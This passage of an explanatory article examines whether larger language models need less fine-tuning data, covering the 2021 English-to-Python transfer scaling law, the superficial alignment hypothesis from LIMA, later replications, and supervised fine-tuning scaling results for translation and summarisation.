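# Why larger language models may need less fine-tuning data: transfer scaling and the superficial alignment hypothesis

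## Pretraining, fine-tuning and the two claims

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text, and developers usually build one in two stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large general corpus. During fine-tuning, developers train it further on a much smaller dataset chosen for a purpose such as conversation, translation or writing code. Since 2021, researchers have made two claims about fine-tuning. The first, based on measurements, is that the larger the model, the more fine-tuning data its pretraining saves. The second, the superficial alignment hypothesis, is an interpretation that researchers still dispute. It holds that a model gets nearly all its knowledge and ability from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mostly selects which of its existing ways of writing it will use.

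People often cite the two claims together because either would help explain why a large model can become a usable assistant after fine-tuning on a thousand examples. But the claims are different, and a result can support one without bearing on the other.

### Tokens, loss and the stages of training

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are short chunks such as a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. To produce a passage, the software picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text and repeats the step. The model computes the probabilities using numbers called parameters, or weights. A model's size is its number of parameters, which ranges from billions to trillions in modern models. In *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, a lecture on how developers train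 these models, Lambert (2026) puts the usual pretraining corpus at 5 to more than 50 trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and documents.

Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The standard measure of success is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token, averaged over tokens.

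$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(\text{token}_t \mid \text{earlier tokens})$$

The loss $L$ is measured in nats, and lower is better. If a model gave every correct token a probability of 0.25, its loss would be about 1.39 nats. Perplexity is $e^{L}$, so lower perplexity is also better. In this example it is 4, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

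A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model, and it continues whatever text it is given. In an example from Lambert, the input was an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 named George W. Bush and then went on to mention the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3, an assistant model, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. Both models had the fact but presented it differently, which is the kind of difference the superficial alignment hypothesis describes best.

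Post-training covers everything developers do to the weights after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect prompts with good answers and minimise the same cross-entropy loss as in pretraining, but only on the answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. The grade may come from a second model trained to predict which of two answers people prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback), or from a direct check, such as running tests on code.

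This difference matters for the dispute because a supervised example can show the model an answer it would never have written itself, while reinforcement learning can only reward answers the model already produces sometimes. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to be a clearer case of drawing out an existing ability. But many rounds of small changes might still lead a model to give answers that its base version would almost never have given.

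### The measured claim, and how to read a power law

Two quantities follow a power law when one is proportional to a fixed power of the other, $y = kx^{p}$. When $x$ is multiplied by some factor, the exponent $p$ determines the factor by which $y$ changes, whatever the starting value of $x$. With an exponent of 0.38, multiplying $x$ by 10 multiplies $y$ by $10^{0.38}$, or about 2.4, and multiplying $x$ by 100 multiplies $y$ by about 5.8. Doubling $y$ takes about 6.2 times as much $x$. The constant $k$ sets the absolute amounts but doesn't affect these ratios. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the relation is a straight line with slope $p$.

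The figure of 0.38 comes from Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, the source of the measured claim. They pretrained models of many sizes on English text, fine-tuned them on code in the programming language Python, and compared each with a model of the same size that had seen only Python. Their measure, effective data transferred, is the extra Python that the Python-only model would have needed to reach the same loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model fine-tuned on 1 million characters of Python matches a same-sized model that learned from scratch on 50 million. Pretraining was then worth 49 million characters. Their fitted law is

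$$D_T = k\,(D_F)^{\alpha}\,N^{\beta}, \qquad \beta = 0.38$$

where $D_T$ is the effective data transferred, $D_F$ the amount of fine-tuning data and $N$ the number of parameters. For a model ten times as large, fine-tuned on the same million characters, the 49 million would become about 118 million.

The exact claim is therefore fairly narrow. It concerns loss on held-out Python and holds when fine-tuning data is scarce, which Hernandez and colleagues define as at most a tenth of what a model would need to come within 1% of its best possible performance. They fine-tuned by plain next-token prediction and wrote that it was unclear how far the findings would carry over to supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Most of what developers now call post-training is one or the other, so applying the law to chat assistants is an extrapolation.

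### The contested claim

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. They wrote that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with users. In other words, the model picks up many ways of writing from its corpus, and alignment teaches it to use the one that suits a conversation. As a corollary, if alignment is largely a matter of learning style, a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a pretrained model. Their evidence was the LIMA model, a chat assistant that they made with 1,000 examples.

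For Zhou and colleagues, an aligned model is one that reliably answers in the style of a helpful AI assistant. In AI safety, "alignment" usually means something harder, that a system's goals are the ones people want it to have. To avoid confusion, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, write "adapted" instead of "aligned", and keep the name "superficial alignment hypothesis" only for historical reasons.

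They also complain, fairly, that nobody had defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "subdistribution of formats". For example, a model can learn from a small number of examples to work through mathematics problems in long written steps. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) treats this as formatting, on the view that the model could already reason and fine-tuning taught it to write the reasoning out. Nathan Lambert, whose lecture supplied the example above, calls a similar change "far from 'superficial'" in *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnects, because it raises scores across a whole suite of reasoning tests. Yet he too thinks that post-training mostly brings out what is already latent in the base model. Much of the disagreement is over whether a way of writing still counts as a format when it changes what a model can solve.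 Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose to settle such cases by measuring the length of the program needed to get a given score from a pretrained model.

### Statements of the idea before 2023

The idea predates its name. In 2021 Solaiman and Dennison, in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 language model on 80 questions and answers written to reflect chosen values on topics such as health, violence and human beauty. The dataset was about 120 kilobytes, roughly one five-millionth the size of GPT-3's 570 gigabytes of training data. People who did not know which model had written each text rated the fine-tuned models closer to the intended values than both the base models and control models fine-tuned on a similar amount of ordinary, well-written prose. On most capability tests, the largest model stayed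 within 1% of its original accuracy.

The ratings also improved with model size, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021) concludes from this that people would need relatively fewer samples to adapt large models, which comes close to joining the two claims. But the comparison used the same 80 samples at every model size. It supports the idea that the same data has a larger effect on larger models, and the conclusion that they need less data is an inference from that.

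A clearer forerunner of the hypothesis appeared in January 2022 in OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, which announced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on human demonstrations and then on human preferences. Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike, who wrote it, suggested that this training "unlocks" abilities which were present in GPT-3 all along, though prompts by themselves rarely brought them out. They reasoned that the procedure could teach the model little that was new because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining.

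This argument depends on the budget figure, and according to Lambert, developers have since moved far more computing power into every stage of post-training. By his figures, InstructGPT used about 10,000 instruction examples, and Tülu 3, two years later, used about a million. The argument also assumes that a unit of fine-tuning data teaches about as much as a unit of pretraining data, but a carefully chosen dataset might well teach more.

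In the InstructGPT evaluations, people preferred the outputs of a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, begins with the point that making a model bigger does not inherently make it better at following a user's intent. The smaller model probably did not know more than GPT-3. Preference judgments are very sensitive to whether a model does what the user asked, so the less capable model can be preferred by a wide margin, which matters when interpreting later evidence.

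### How the claims come apart, and three questions

Larger models could need fewer examples and still learn something new from each one. A fluent Spanish speaker learns Portuguese faster than a Korean speaker does, but still has to learn it. The Python experiments are consistent with this. Pretraining on English reduced the amount of Python data a model needed, and the reduction was greater for larger models, but this doesn't show that the models could already write Python.

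Fine-tuning could equally be superficial at every model size. If a small model and one a hundred times larger each needed about a thousand examples to learn which conversational format to use, the hypothesis would be true, but the amount of data needed would not depend on size. The two claims also use different measures. Hernandez and colleagues measured loss, while Zhou and colleagues found that perplexity, which is another form of loss, did not track the quality of LIMA's answers, so they chose among versions of the model by hand.

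Much of the confusion in this literature comes from running together three questions:

- How many examples does it take to reach a given score?
- What score can fine-tuning reach at all?
- Was the ability there before fine-tuning began?

A model can stop improving after a few fine-tuning examples and still score poorly. Zhou and colleagues cite an example of this for their corollary. In *A Few More Examples May Be Worth Billions of Parameters*, Kirstain, Lewis and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned four sizes of T5, a Google model pretrained by filling in gaps in text, on 12 tasks with between 32 and 2,048 examples. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions that the model must answer from memory, the 800-million-parameter version got 12.0% right after 32 examples and 10.7% after 2,048. GPT-3 got 71.2% with at most 64 examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning. More examples of the same kind did not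 help T5, presumably because the missing facts were in neither the examples nor the model.

On SQuAD 2, where the answer is in a passage supplied with the question, the same T5 model's score rose from 39.4 to 78.9 over the same range, passing GPT-3's 69.8. The researchers then tested one set of questions with and without candidate answers, so that differences in difficulty between datasets could not explain the results. As examples increased, the largest T5's score rose from 64.2 to 75.4 with candidate answers, but only from 14.7 to 17.5 without them.

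These results support half of the hypothesis, since knowledge recall in these experiments improved with model size but hardly at all with a couple of thousand fine-tuning examples. They fit the corollary less well, because performance on most tasks was still improving with twice as many examples as LIMA used. They also somewhat support the idea that larger models need less data in a supervised setting, although the saving was modest, with the 800-million-parameter model needing about four times as many examples to compete with the 3-billion-parameter one.

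The hardest of the three questions is whether the model already had the ability, because fine-tuning can raise its score either way. Lambert mentions OLMoE, an open model whose average on a set of evaluations rose from 35 to 48 when its developers reworked the post-training and left most of the pretraining alone. He takes this as latent ability coming out, but the rise could also be explained by the model learning something new. In the same essay he grants that post-training can teach new skills, that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new, and that it is often safer to assume the model saw it in pretraining. That is a sensible default for a corpus of trillions of tokens, but it makes the hypothesis difficult to refute.

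*Continually self-improving AI* contains the strongest recent version of the claim, that no amount of post-training can elicit a capability the model never acquired in pretraining. Read literally, this is true by definition, because eliciting an ability means bringing out one that already exists. The substantive claim is that post-training cannot add abilities, and supporting it would require evidence from cases where developers spent heavily on post-training. Lambert leaves the matter open for large-scale reinforcement learning. He describes a run on the 32-billion-parameter model Olmo 3.1 that took about 28 days on 224 graphics processors. Its scores were still rising when the team had to stop, but that would be expected whether the model was learning new abilities or training was slowly eliciting existing ones.

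## From English text to Python code: the 2021 scaling law for transfer

The idea that larger models need less fine-tuning data goes back to Python experiments by Hernandez and colleagues at OpenAI, who measured the value of pretraining as an amount of data.

English and Python suited the question because they overlap only slightly. Python files contain English comments and function names, but Python itself is a formal language for programming computers. The researchers expected that people would often want to move models between kinds of data at least this different, and that many tasks would never have enough data to train a large model from scratch.

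### Reading transfer off a from-scratch curve

Some models in the experiments trained only on Python. Others pretrained on English text before fine-tuning on Python, and a third group pretrained on an equal mix of English text and code in other programming languages (mostly C, Java, JavaScript and C++) before the same fine-tuning.

The English text, 24 billion characters, came from web pages, Wikipedia and books. The Python code, 22 billion characters, came from public GitHub repositories, and the researchers held back 3% of it for testing. Model sizes and dataset sizes each spanned four orders of magnitude. Every run continued until the model reached its best loss, so the main results show how good a model can get from a given amount of data, regardless of training time.

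To measure transfer for one model size, the researchers trained models of that size from scratch on increasing amounts of Python and plotted the loss of each. From this curve, they read off how much Python a from-scratch model needs to match the fine-tuned model's loss. This amount is the total effective data, $D_E$. Subtracting the Python used for fine-tuning, $D_F$, gives $D_T = D_E - D_F$.

In the example labelled on the paper's plot, researchers fine-tune a model with 40 million parameters on 300,000 characters of Python, about as much text as a short novel. They estimate from the plot that pretraining helped as much as adding roughly a thousand times that much Python.

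Estimates of effective data transferred become less reliable as data becomes plentiful. The loss curve of a model trained from scratch flattens once the model has seen most of the data it can use, and a small difference in loss then corresponds to a very large difference in data. Hernandez and colleagues suspect this is one reason their formula stops fitting outside the low-data regime.

### The law and its coefficients

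Within that regime, the law $D_T = k(D_F)^{\alpha}N^{\beta}$ fitted well over four orders of magnitude in model size and three in fine-tuning data. Both data quantities are in characters, and $N$ leaves out the parameters that represent the vocabulary and the positions of tokens. The two pretraining corpora gave these coefficients:

| Pretraining data | $k$ | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
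| English text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| English text and non-Python code | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

The researchers found the formula by trying different ways of plotting their results. Plots of $D_T$ alone gave noisy lines, so they plotted the fraction of a model's effective data that comes from transfer, $D_T/(D_F + D_T)$. They used logit axes, which show a fraction $f$ as the logarithm of $f/(1-f)$. For this fraction, $f/(1-f)$ equals $D_T/D_F$, so a straight line on these axes means that $D_T/D_F$ follows a power law in model size. The lines for different amounts of Python had about the same slope, and the researchers used 0.38 for all of them.

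Because $\beta$ was the same for both corpora, Hernandez and colleagues suggest that it depends only on the model architecture and the target data, and that it measures how well the architecture generalises to that target. The evidence is thin, because they tested only one architecture on one target, and half of the second corpus was the same kind of English text as the first.

Dividing a model's total effective data by the Python it actually read gives what the researchers call the effective data multiplier, the factor by which pretraining stretches the fine-tuning set. When data is scarce, $D_T$ is far larger than $D_F$, so the multiplier $M$ is close to $D_T/D_F$, and the law gives

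$$M \approx \frac{k\,N^{\beta}}{(D_F)^{1-\alpha}}$$

For the model with 40 million parameters, $N^{0.38}$ is about 774, and multiplying by $k$ gives about 14.7 million. With 300,000 characters of Python, the denominator is $300{,}000^{0.82}$, or about 31,000. Dividing gives a multiplier of about 475, so $D_T$ is about 142 million characters.

This is half the amount the researchers read from their plot. A twofold difference isn't alarming for a formula that covers such wide ranges, but it shows that any single amount computed from it is only a rough estimate. The ratios between model sizes are probably more trustworthy than the absolute numbers.

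The word "multiplier" can also mislead, because the benefit of pretraining is much closer to a fixed amount of Python than to a fixed multiple. It would be a fixed multiple if $\alpha$ were 1 and a fixed amount if $\alpha$ were 0, and $\alpha$ is 0.18. Increasing the 40-million-parameter model's Python data tenfold, from 300,000 to 3 million characters, cuts the multiplier from 475 to about 72, while $D_T$ rises only from 142 million to about 215 million characters.

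### Trading model size for data

Suppose a developer can either collect more fine-tuning data or start from a larger model. To compare the two options, hold $D_T$ fixed and ask how $D_F$ has to change as $N$ grows:

$$(D_F)^{\alpha}\,N^{\beta} = \text{constant} \quad\Rightarrow\quad D_F \propto N^{-\beta/\alpha}$$

For models pretrained on English, $\beta/\alpha$ is $0.38/0.18$, or about 2.1. Hernandez and colleagues round this to 2 and conclude that making a model ten times as large helps about as much as using 100 times the fine-tuning data (about 130 times without the rounding). The larger model would therefore need about a hundredth of the Python data to match the smaller one. This estimate supports the idea that larger models need less fine-tuning data, but it comes with a condition.

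Equal $D_T$ means equal loss only when data limits the models' performance. Each model's effective data is measured against from-scratch models of the same size. If a small model and a large one both have 142 million characters of effective data, their losses match only if small and large from-scratch models do equally well on 142 million characters of Python. This happens when Python is so scarce that extra parameters don't help a from-scratch model. If the small model is too small to make full use of that much Python, the large one will have a lower loss at the same $D_T$, and the exchange rate will understate the value of size.

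For the mixture of text and code, $\beta/\alpha$ is about 4, so ten times the parameters would increase transfer as much as roughly 9,000 times the Python. Model size matters as much as before, since $\beta$ is the same, but each additional character of Python adds less transfer, so it takes much more Python to match the gain from a larger model.

Hernandez and colleagues interpret $\alpha$ as a measure of how close the pretraining data is to the target, with a smaller value meaning closer. They call this proximity "directed" because English might be closer to Python, in this sense, than Python is to English. A plausible explanation for the small $\alpha$ is that a model pretrained on C and Java has already learned much of what it would otherwise learn from its first Python files. It starts well ahead of the text-only model, which shows up in the larger $k$, and its lead shrinks as the text-only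 model trains on more Python. In the formula, the mixture gives about 11 times as much effective data as plain text at one character of Python, but less than 4 times as much at 300,000 characters.

The researchers were a little surprised that the lead wasn't larger, because before the experiments they would have guessed that making half of the pretraining data code would increase the effective data more than tenfold. They took the modest gain as a sign that training on Python prepares a model for Python much better than training on other programming languages does.

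### Why pretrained models keep improving with size

Models trained from scratch on a fixed amount of Python improved with size up to a point and then stopped. Pretrained models fine-tuned on the same Python kept improving with size, though more slowly once data became scarce.

An earlier scaling law for models trained from scratch helps to explain this. It gives the loss in terms of model size $N$ and dataset size $D$:

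$$L \approx \left[\left(\frac{N_C}{N}\right)^{a} + \frac{D_C}{D}\right]^{c}$$

Here $N_C$, $D_C$, $a$ and $c$ are constants. If $D$ stays fixed while the model grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the second doesn't move, so the loss runs into a floor of $(D_C/D)^{c}$. For pretrained models, Hernandez and colleagues replaced $D$ with the effective data transferred:

$$L \approx \left[\left(\frac{N_C}{N}\right)^{a} + \frac{D_C}{k\,(D_F)^{\alpha}\,N^{\beta}}\right]^{c}$$

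Now $N$ is in the denominator of both terms, so both shrink as the model grows. A larger model learns more from the pretraining corpus, and some of what it learns is useful for Python, so it performs as if it had been fine-tuned on more Python data. A model trained from scratch has only the Python data to learn from. The improvement must eventually stop, though, because no model can predict every token of a program.

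The combined formula is more useful for explanation than for prediction. When the researchers fitted the from-scratch version to their own Python runs, the fit was too poor to rely on. They thought more careful tuning of the training runs might have fixed this, and meanwhile measured pretrained models only relative to from-scratch ones.

In the same experiments, pretrained models fine-tuned on 300 million characters of Python also reached a lower loss than models trained from scratch with the same amount of computing, and the gap widened with model size. This comparison leaves out the computing used for pretraining, which is reasonable for a developer who downloads an existing model but less so for one who has to build it. With about 30 times as much Python, the lowest loss for a given amount of computing was similar with and without pretraining, although pretrained models stayed close to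 the lowest achievable loss for more of their training.

### An extrapolation to GPT-3

GPT-3 had recently shown that a large model could often do a task after seeing a few examples in its prompt. Hernandez and colleagues used their law to suggest why, though they labelled the calculation as speculative.

The formula gives zero transfer when $D_F$ is zero, so they used a single character of Python to stand for no examples. For a model of GPT-3's size pretrained on text, $D_T$ is then about 370 million characters. Before seeing any Python examples, such a model should predict Python about as well as a same-sized model trained from scratch on 370 million characters of Python. Adding 300 characters of examples multiplies the effective data by $300^{0.18}$, or about 2.8. For a model pretrained on the mixture of text and code, $D_T$ starts at 4.1 billion characters, and the same examples multiply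 it by only 1.7.

On this basis they found it unsurprising that GPT-3 scored 10 to 15 points higher with a few examples than with none on SuperGLUE, a set of tests of English comprehension. But they acknowledged that the calculation extrapolates to a model about 100 times larger than their largest and to about 100,000 times less data than their smallest fine-tuning set. They also acknowledged that it assumes a character in a prompt helps as much as a character of fine-tuning data. In addition, the coefficients describe Python, while SuperGLUE is in English, so the law is an analogy for GPT-3's scores rather than evidence about them.

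### Ossification

Pretraining sometimes made models worse. When 1-million-parameter models were trained on more than 100 million characters of Python, those trained from scratch reached a lower loss than those pretrained on English. The pretrained model's effective data is then smaller than the amount of Python it was trained on, so $D_T$ is negative. The researchers called this ossification, because pretraining seemed to harden the weights so that they could no longer adapt well to new data.

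Small pretrained models still performed worse than models trained from scratch, even after training on 10 or 100 times as much Python as should have brought them within 1% of their best possible performance. Hernandez and colleagues compared pretraining in these cases to an especially bad starting point that a model has trouble leaving. They said that better tuning, which they did not test, might have fixed the problem, and that large models might behave quite differently.

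At least for small models, ossification is hard to reconcile with the view that fine-tuning on Python mainly selected an ability they already had. These models had to learn Python from the fine-tuning data, and what they had learned earlier interfered.

Later experiments have found related effects in larger models, including models pretrained for too long. The closest parallel to the original setting is in multilingual training. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) compared a model trained from scratch on one language with a multilingual checkpoint that continued training on that language alone. For models with 2 billion parameters, across eight languages, the checkpoint was ahead at first, but the from-scratch model overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens.

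"Scaling Laws for Transfer" also measured how much computation a model trained from scratch needs to catch up with a pretrained one. This grew as $N^{1.65}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. The paper estimates computation as $6ND$, where $D$ is the number of training tokens, so the tokens needed to catch up grow as about $N^{0.65}$. A pretrained model ten times as large would keep its advantage for about 4.5 times as many tokens. This fits the general pattern that pretraining helps larger models more.

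It is less clear whether this is the same phenomenon as ossification. Longpre and colleagues compared models after equal amounts of training, while Hernandez and colleagues trained each model until it reached its best loss. The multilingual checkpoint had also already been trained on some text in the target language. Longpre and colleagues offer no hypothesis for why the crossover comes sooner in some languages than in others, and they warn that it would shift with a different mixture of languages or longer pretraining.

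### Stray Python and other doubts

Web pages contain snippets of code, so the "English" corpus may have included some Python. If so, a pretrained model could do well on Python partly because it had already been trained on some, and not only because of transfer from English.

Before any fine-tuning, Hernandez and colleagues' larger pretrained models predicted Python about as well as models trained from scratch on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the text corpus. If the corpus happened to contain 0.3% Python, that alone could explain the result. They tested this without counting the Python already there, by mixing in a further 0.3% and pretraining again. If they had measured only stray Python, the effective amount of Python should have doubled. It rose 4.5 times, so they concluded that most of what they had measured was transfer from text.

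The conclusion holds up, though the test is indirect. The added Python was worth about 3.5 times its own length. If stray Python was worth as much per character, it could have produced the whole original effect while making up less than 0.09% of the corpus. Even then, actual Python would account for less than a third of the 0.3%, and the rest would come from reading English, which made each character of Python more useful. The test does not show that a corpus with no Python would have helped as much. This hardly matters for the practical claim, because every real pretraining corpus contains some code, but it matters more for a theory of what models learn from English alone.

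Besides the doubt about supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the researchers listed several other limitations:

- They measured transfer to one target, Python, and did not know whether other pairs of datasets would follow a power law.
- They took most of their training settings from earlier work on training language models from scratch on English. A handful of searches for better learning rates, for larger models on small datasets, found no improvement, but these weren't comprehensive.
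- On the smallest datasets, training ended before the learning rate had finished its planned warm-up, which could have distorted the results.
- They tested only transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models.

The distorted learning-rate schedule may be the most serious of these problems for the law itself, because the law is meant for scarce data and the schedule was furthest from what the researchers intended on the smallest datasets. If a better schedule had helped pretrained models more than models trained from scratch, or the reverse, $\alpha$ and $k$ would change. It is less clear that the growth with model size would disappear.

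### Has anyone repeated it?

Later studies have followed up parts of the experiment, but no one appears to have repeated all of it at the scale of current models. The study closest to a direct repetition appeared two months later, in April 2021. It used the same measure of effective data but replaced Python with German, Spanish and Chinese, using English models of up to 124 million parameters. Pretraining helped most with German, then Spanish, then Chinese, and it helped larger models more in all three languages. In a 16-million-parameter model, pretraining stopped helping at about 10 million tokens of Chinese, compared with about 100 million tokens of Spanish.

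These results support the direction of the original finding for three new targets, but they are weaker evidence for its exponents. The models were small, and all of them used tokenizers suited to English, which put the other languages at a disadvantage, Chinese probably most of all. The fine-tuning text for different languages also came from different sources, so the datasets may explain some of the differences between languages.

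Zheng, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Language Barriers*, ran a larger study with 40 model sizes, from 40 million to 5 billion parameters. They compared continuing to pretrain existing models in a new language with training from scratch. The continued models reached a low loss faster, and the savings scaled with model size. A 2-billion-parameter model pretrained on English needed about half the computation to reach the same loss on Chinese text as one trained from scratch. Like the 2021 law, their formula for loss has a term that combines data and parameters. How well transfer worked also depended on the length of training and the languages involved. But continued pretraining uses very large amounts of the new language, so the study provides little evidence about transfer when target data is scarce.

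The most direct attempt to go beyond Python was by Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, noted that the original work covered only English to Python and ignored the amount of pretraining. He took a single model with 2.8 billion parameters at different stages of its pretraining and fine-tuned it on small samples of five kinds of data:

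- recent mathematics papers
- a statistics textbook
- company emails from Enron
- made-up biographies set in a fictional world
- the genome of a house cat

He fitted a different formula, in which $p$ is the amount of pretraining and $f$ the amount of fine-tuning data:

$$L = (A\,p^{-\alpha} + G)\,f^{-\beta} + E$$

The exponents here are not the ones in the 2021 law. $G$ is what Barnett calls the transfer gap, the part of the problem that only fine-tuning data can reduce, even after unlimited pretraining. $E$ is the part that no amount of data can remove. The transfer gap ranged from 0.17 for the mathematics papers to 2.57 for the fictional biographies. The cat genome had a gap of only 0.55, which surprised Barnett. He suggested that genomes have little structure for a model to learn, so fine-tuning data can't add much.

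So the value of pretraining depends heavily on the target, which is a good reason not to apply coefficients from Python to anything else. Barnett's formula also conflicts with the Python law on what happens as fine-tuning data grows. In Barnett's formula, the data a model without pretraining needs to match a pretrained model's loss is always proportional to the fine-tuning data, so the multiplier is constant. In the Python law, the multiplier falls almost in inverse proportion to the fine-tuning data. They can't both be right over the same range. The discrepancy may come from the very different amounts of data in the two studies, or from fitting two formulas that were chosen for convenience and wouldn't agree everywhere.

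Barnett's study did not measure the effect of model size. He had meant to include it, but judged that gathering enough results for a law in three variables would cost too much. He speculates that larger models have a smaller transfer gap, which would explain why pretraining seems to work so well for them, and leaves that for others to test.

Hernandez and colleagues measured transfer in only one direction, from English text to Python code. Other work supports the idea that the direction matters. Longpre and colleagues trained models on pairs of languages in equal proportions and scored how much each language helped the other. They measured 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest of a 38-by-38 grid of languages. Across all pairs, how much language A helped language B had almost no relation to how much B helped A, although closely related languages such as French and Spanish tended to help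 each other about equally.

None of these studies re-estimated the exponent of 0.38, which the claim about larger models depends on. Later scaling laws for supervised fine-tuning, on tasks such as translation, predict loss directly and do not use effective data. "Scaling Laws for Transfer" notes that GPT-3 was already about two orders of magnitude larger than the models in its experiments, so the largest of these had very roughly 2 billion parameters. Applying the exponent to a model with a trillion parameters means extrapolating by a factor of several hundred from results on a single pair of datasets.

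## Model size against example count in translation and summarisation

Hernandez and colleagues left open whether their law holds for supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns from inputs paired with desired outputs. In *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how model size and the number of examples trade off in this setting for translation and summarisation.

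### One recipe at five sizes

The Google researchers pretrained two families of models, one on about 280 billion tokens of English and German and the other on about 206 billion tokens of English and Chinese. Each family had models with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 billion parameters, all trained the same way. They fine-tuned the German family to translate English into German and to summarise articles in four languages, and the Chinese family to translate English into Chinese.

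The study compared three ways of fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. LoRA freezes the pretrained weights and trains small low-rank matrices added to them, which for the smallest model came to 0.19% of its parameters. Prompt tuning also freezes the model and trains 100 vectors placed before the input like extra tokens. LoRA and prompt tuning used between 8,000 and 100,000 examples. Full fine-tuning used at least 100,000, and up to 900,000 for summarisation, 4.5 million for German translation and 25 million for Chinese.

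A single formula described the results for each task and method:

$$L = A\,N^{-\alpha}\,D_f^{-\beta} + E$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D_f$ the number of examples. $E$ is a floor that is the same for every model size and that more examples cannot lower. Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe the loss directly, whereas in the 2021 law they described effective data. The paper calls $L$ perplexity, but perplexity cannot be below 1 and the formula gives lower values for some of the larger models, so $L$ is presumably the logarithm of perplexity, which is the loss.

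### The exchange rate

To find how many examples a larger model saves, hold $L$ fixed. The floor doesn't change, so the product in front of it can't change either:

$$N^{-\alpha}D_f^{-\beta} = \text{constant} \quad\Rightarrow\quad D_f \propto N^{-\alpha/\beta}$$

The last column of this table gives the factor by which the number of examples needed to reach a given loss falls when the model doubles in size. It is calculated by applying the formula to the fitted exponents.

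| Task | Method | $\alpha$ (size) | $\beta$ (examples) | $\alpha/\beta$ | Saving per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | Full | 0.52 | 0.15 | 3.5 | 11 |
| | LoRA | 0.36 | 0.081 | 4.4 | 22 |
| | Prompt | 0.40 | 0.051 | 7.8 | 230 |
| English to Chinese | Full | 0.34 | 0.14 | 2.4 | 5.4 |
| | LoRA | 0.31 | 0.025 | 12.4 | 5,400 |
| | Prompt | 0.33 | 0.015 | 22 | 4.2 million |
| Summarisation | Full | 0.24 | 0.087 | 2.8 | 6.8 |
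| | LoRA | 0.11 | 0.030 | 3.7 | 13 |
| | Prompt | 0.10 | 0.025 | 4.0 | 16 |

For full fine-tuning, a model ten times as large would need about 270 to 2,900 times fewer examples. The 2021 law gave a figure of about 130, which was probably an underestimate.

The savings for LoRA and prompt tuning are less impressive than they look, because the saving is large when $\beta$ is small, and a small $\beta$ means that extra examples hardly matter. With LoRA on Chinese, going from 8,000 to 100,000 examples reduces the loss above the floor by only about 6%. A slightly larger model easily matches that reduction, so on paper it needs thousands of times fewer examples, but a developer with the smaller model could also have skipped most of the examples with little increase in loss. Every LoRA and prompt row in the table implies a saving of at least 12.5-fold, which is the ratio between the largest and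 smallest LoRA and prompt datasets in the study, so no experiment could have shown a 5,400-fold saving directly.

Full fine-tuning on German is the better case to use because the dataset sizes span a factor of 45. With 4.5 million examples, the formula predicts that the 1-billion-parameter model's loss will be about 0.25 above the floor of 0.75. The 2-billion-parameter model reaches the same loss with about 410,000 examples, one-eleventh as many, which is well within the tested range. The 4-billion-parameter model would need about 37,000, but this is an extrapolation because the smallest dataset for full fine-tuning had 100,000. Doubling the model size cuts the loss above the floor by about 30% if the number of examples is fixed, while doubling the examples cuts it by about 10% if the model size is fixed.

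Zhang and colleagues also scored the translations with BLEURT, a trained measure of translation quality. In five of the six combinations of translation task and method, lower loss correlated almost perfectly with better BLEURT scores across model sizes (correlations of −0.98 or stronger). The exception was full fine-tuning on German, where the correlation was −0.18. In that case, a larger model needs fewer examples to reach a given loss, but it is much less clear that it needs fewer to translate well.

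Even so, full fine-tuning was still improving with millions of examples, so these results don't support the idea that it stops helping after a thousand. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with LIMA, writing that a small number of examples can give decent results but that more data still helps, especially when the task is well defined.

### The 16-billion-parameter models and the choice of formula

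The researchers fitted the law to models of up to 8 billion parameters and tested it on the 16-billion-parameter models. The fit there was poor, and worst for LoRA and prompt tuning on Chinese. The researchers suggest that four model sizes are too few to fit the curve well, and that an unstable pretraining run left the 16-billion-parameter Chinese model worse than expected even before fine-tuning.

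The unstable run can't fully explain these errors. Summarisation used the German family, which had no such problem, yet LoRA's average error on held-out results there was 0.022, nearly as large as the 0.026 on Chinese. The formula gives a drop of only about 0.02 when the 16-billion-parameter Chinese model goes from 8,000 to 100,000 examples with LoRA. The typical error is therefore as large as the effect of the extra data, so it is almost impossible to measure from these runs how many examples a larger model saves with LoRA.

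The form of the law matters even more than its coefficients. Zhang and colleagues also tried a formula that adds the two effects instead of multiplying them:

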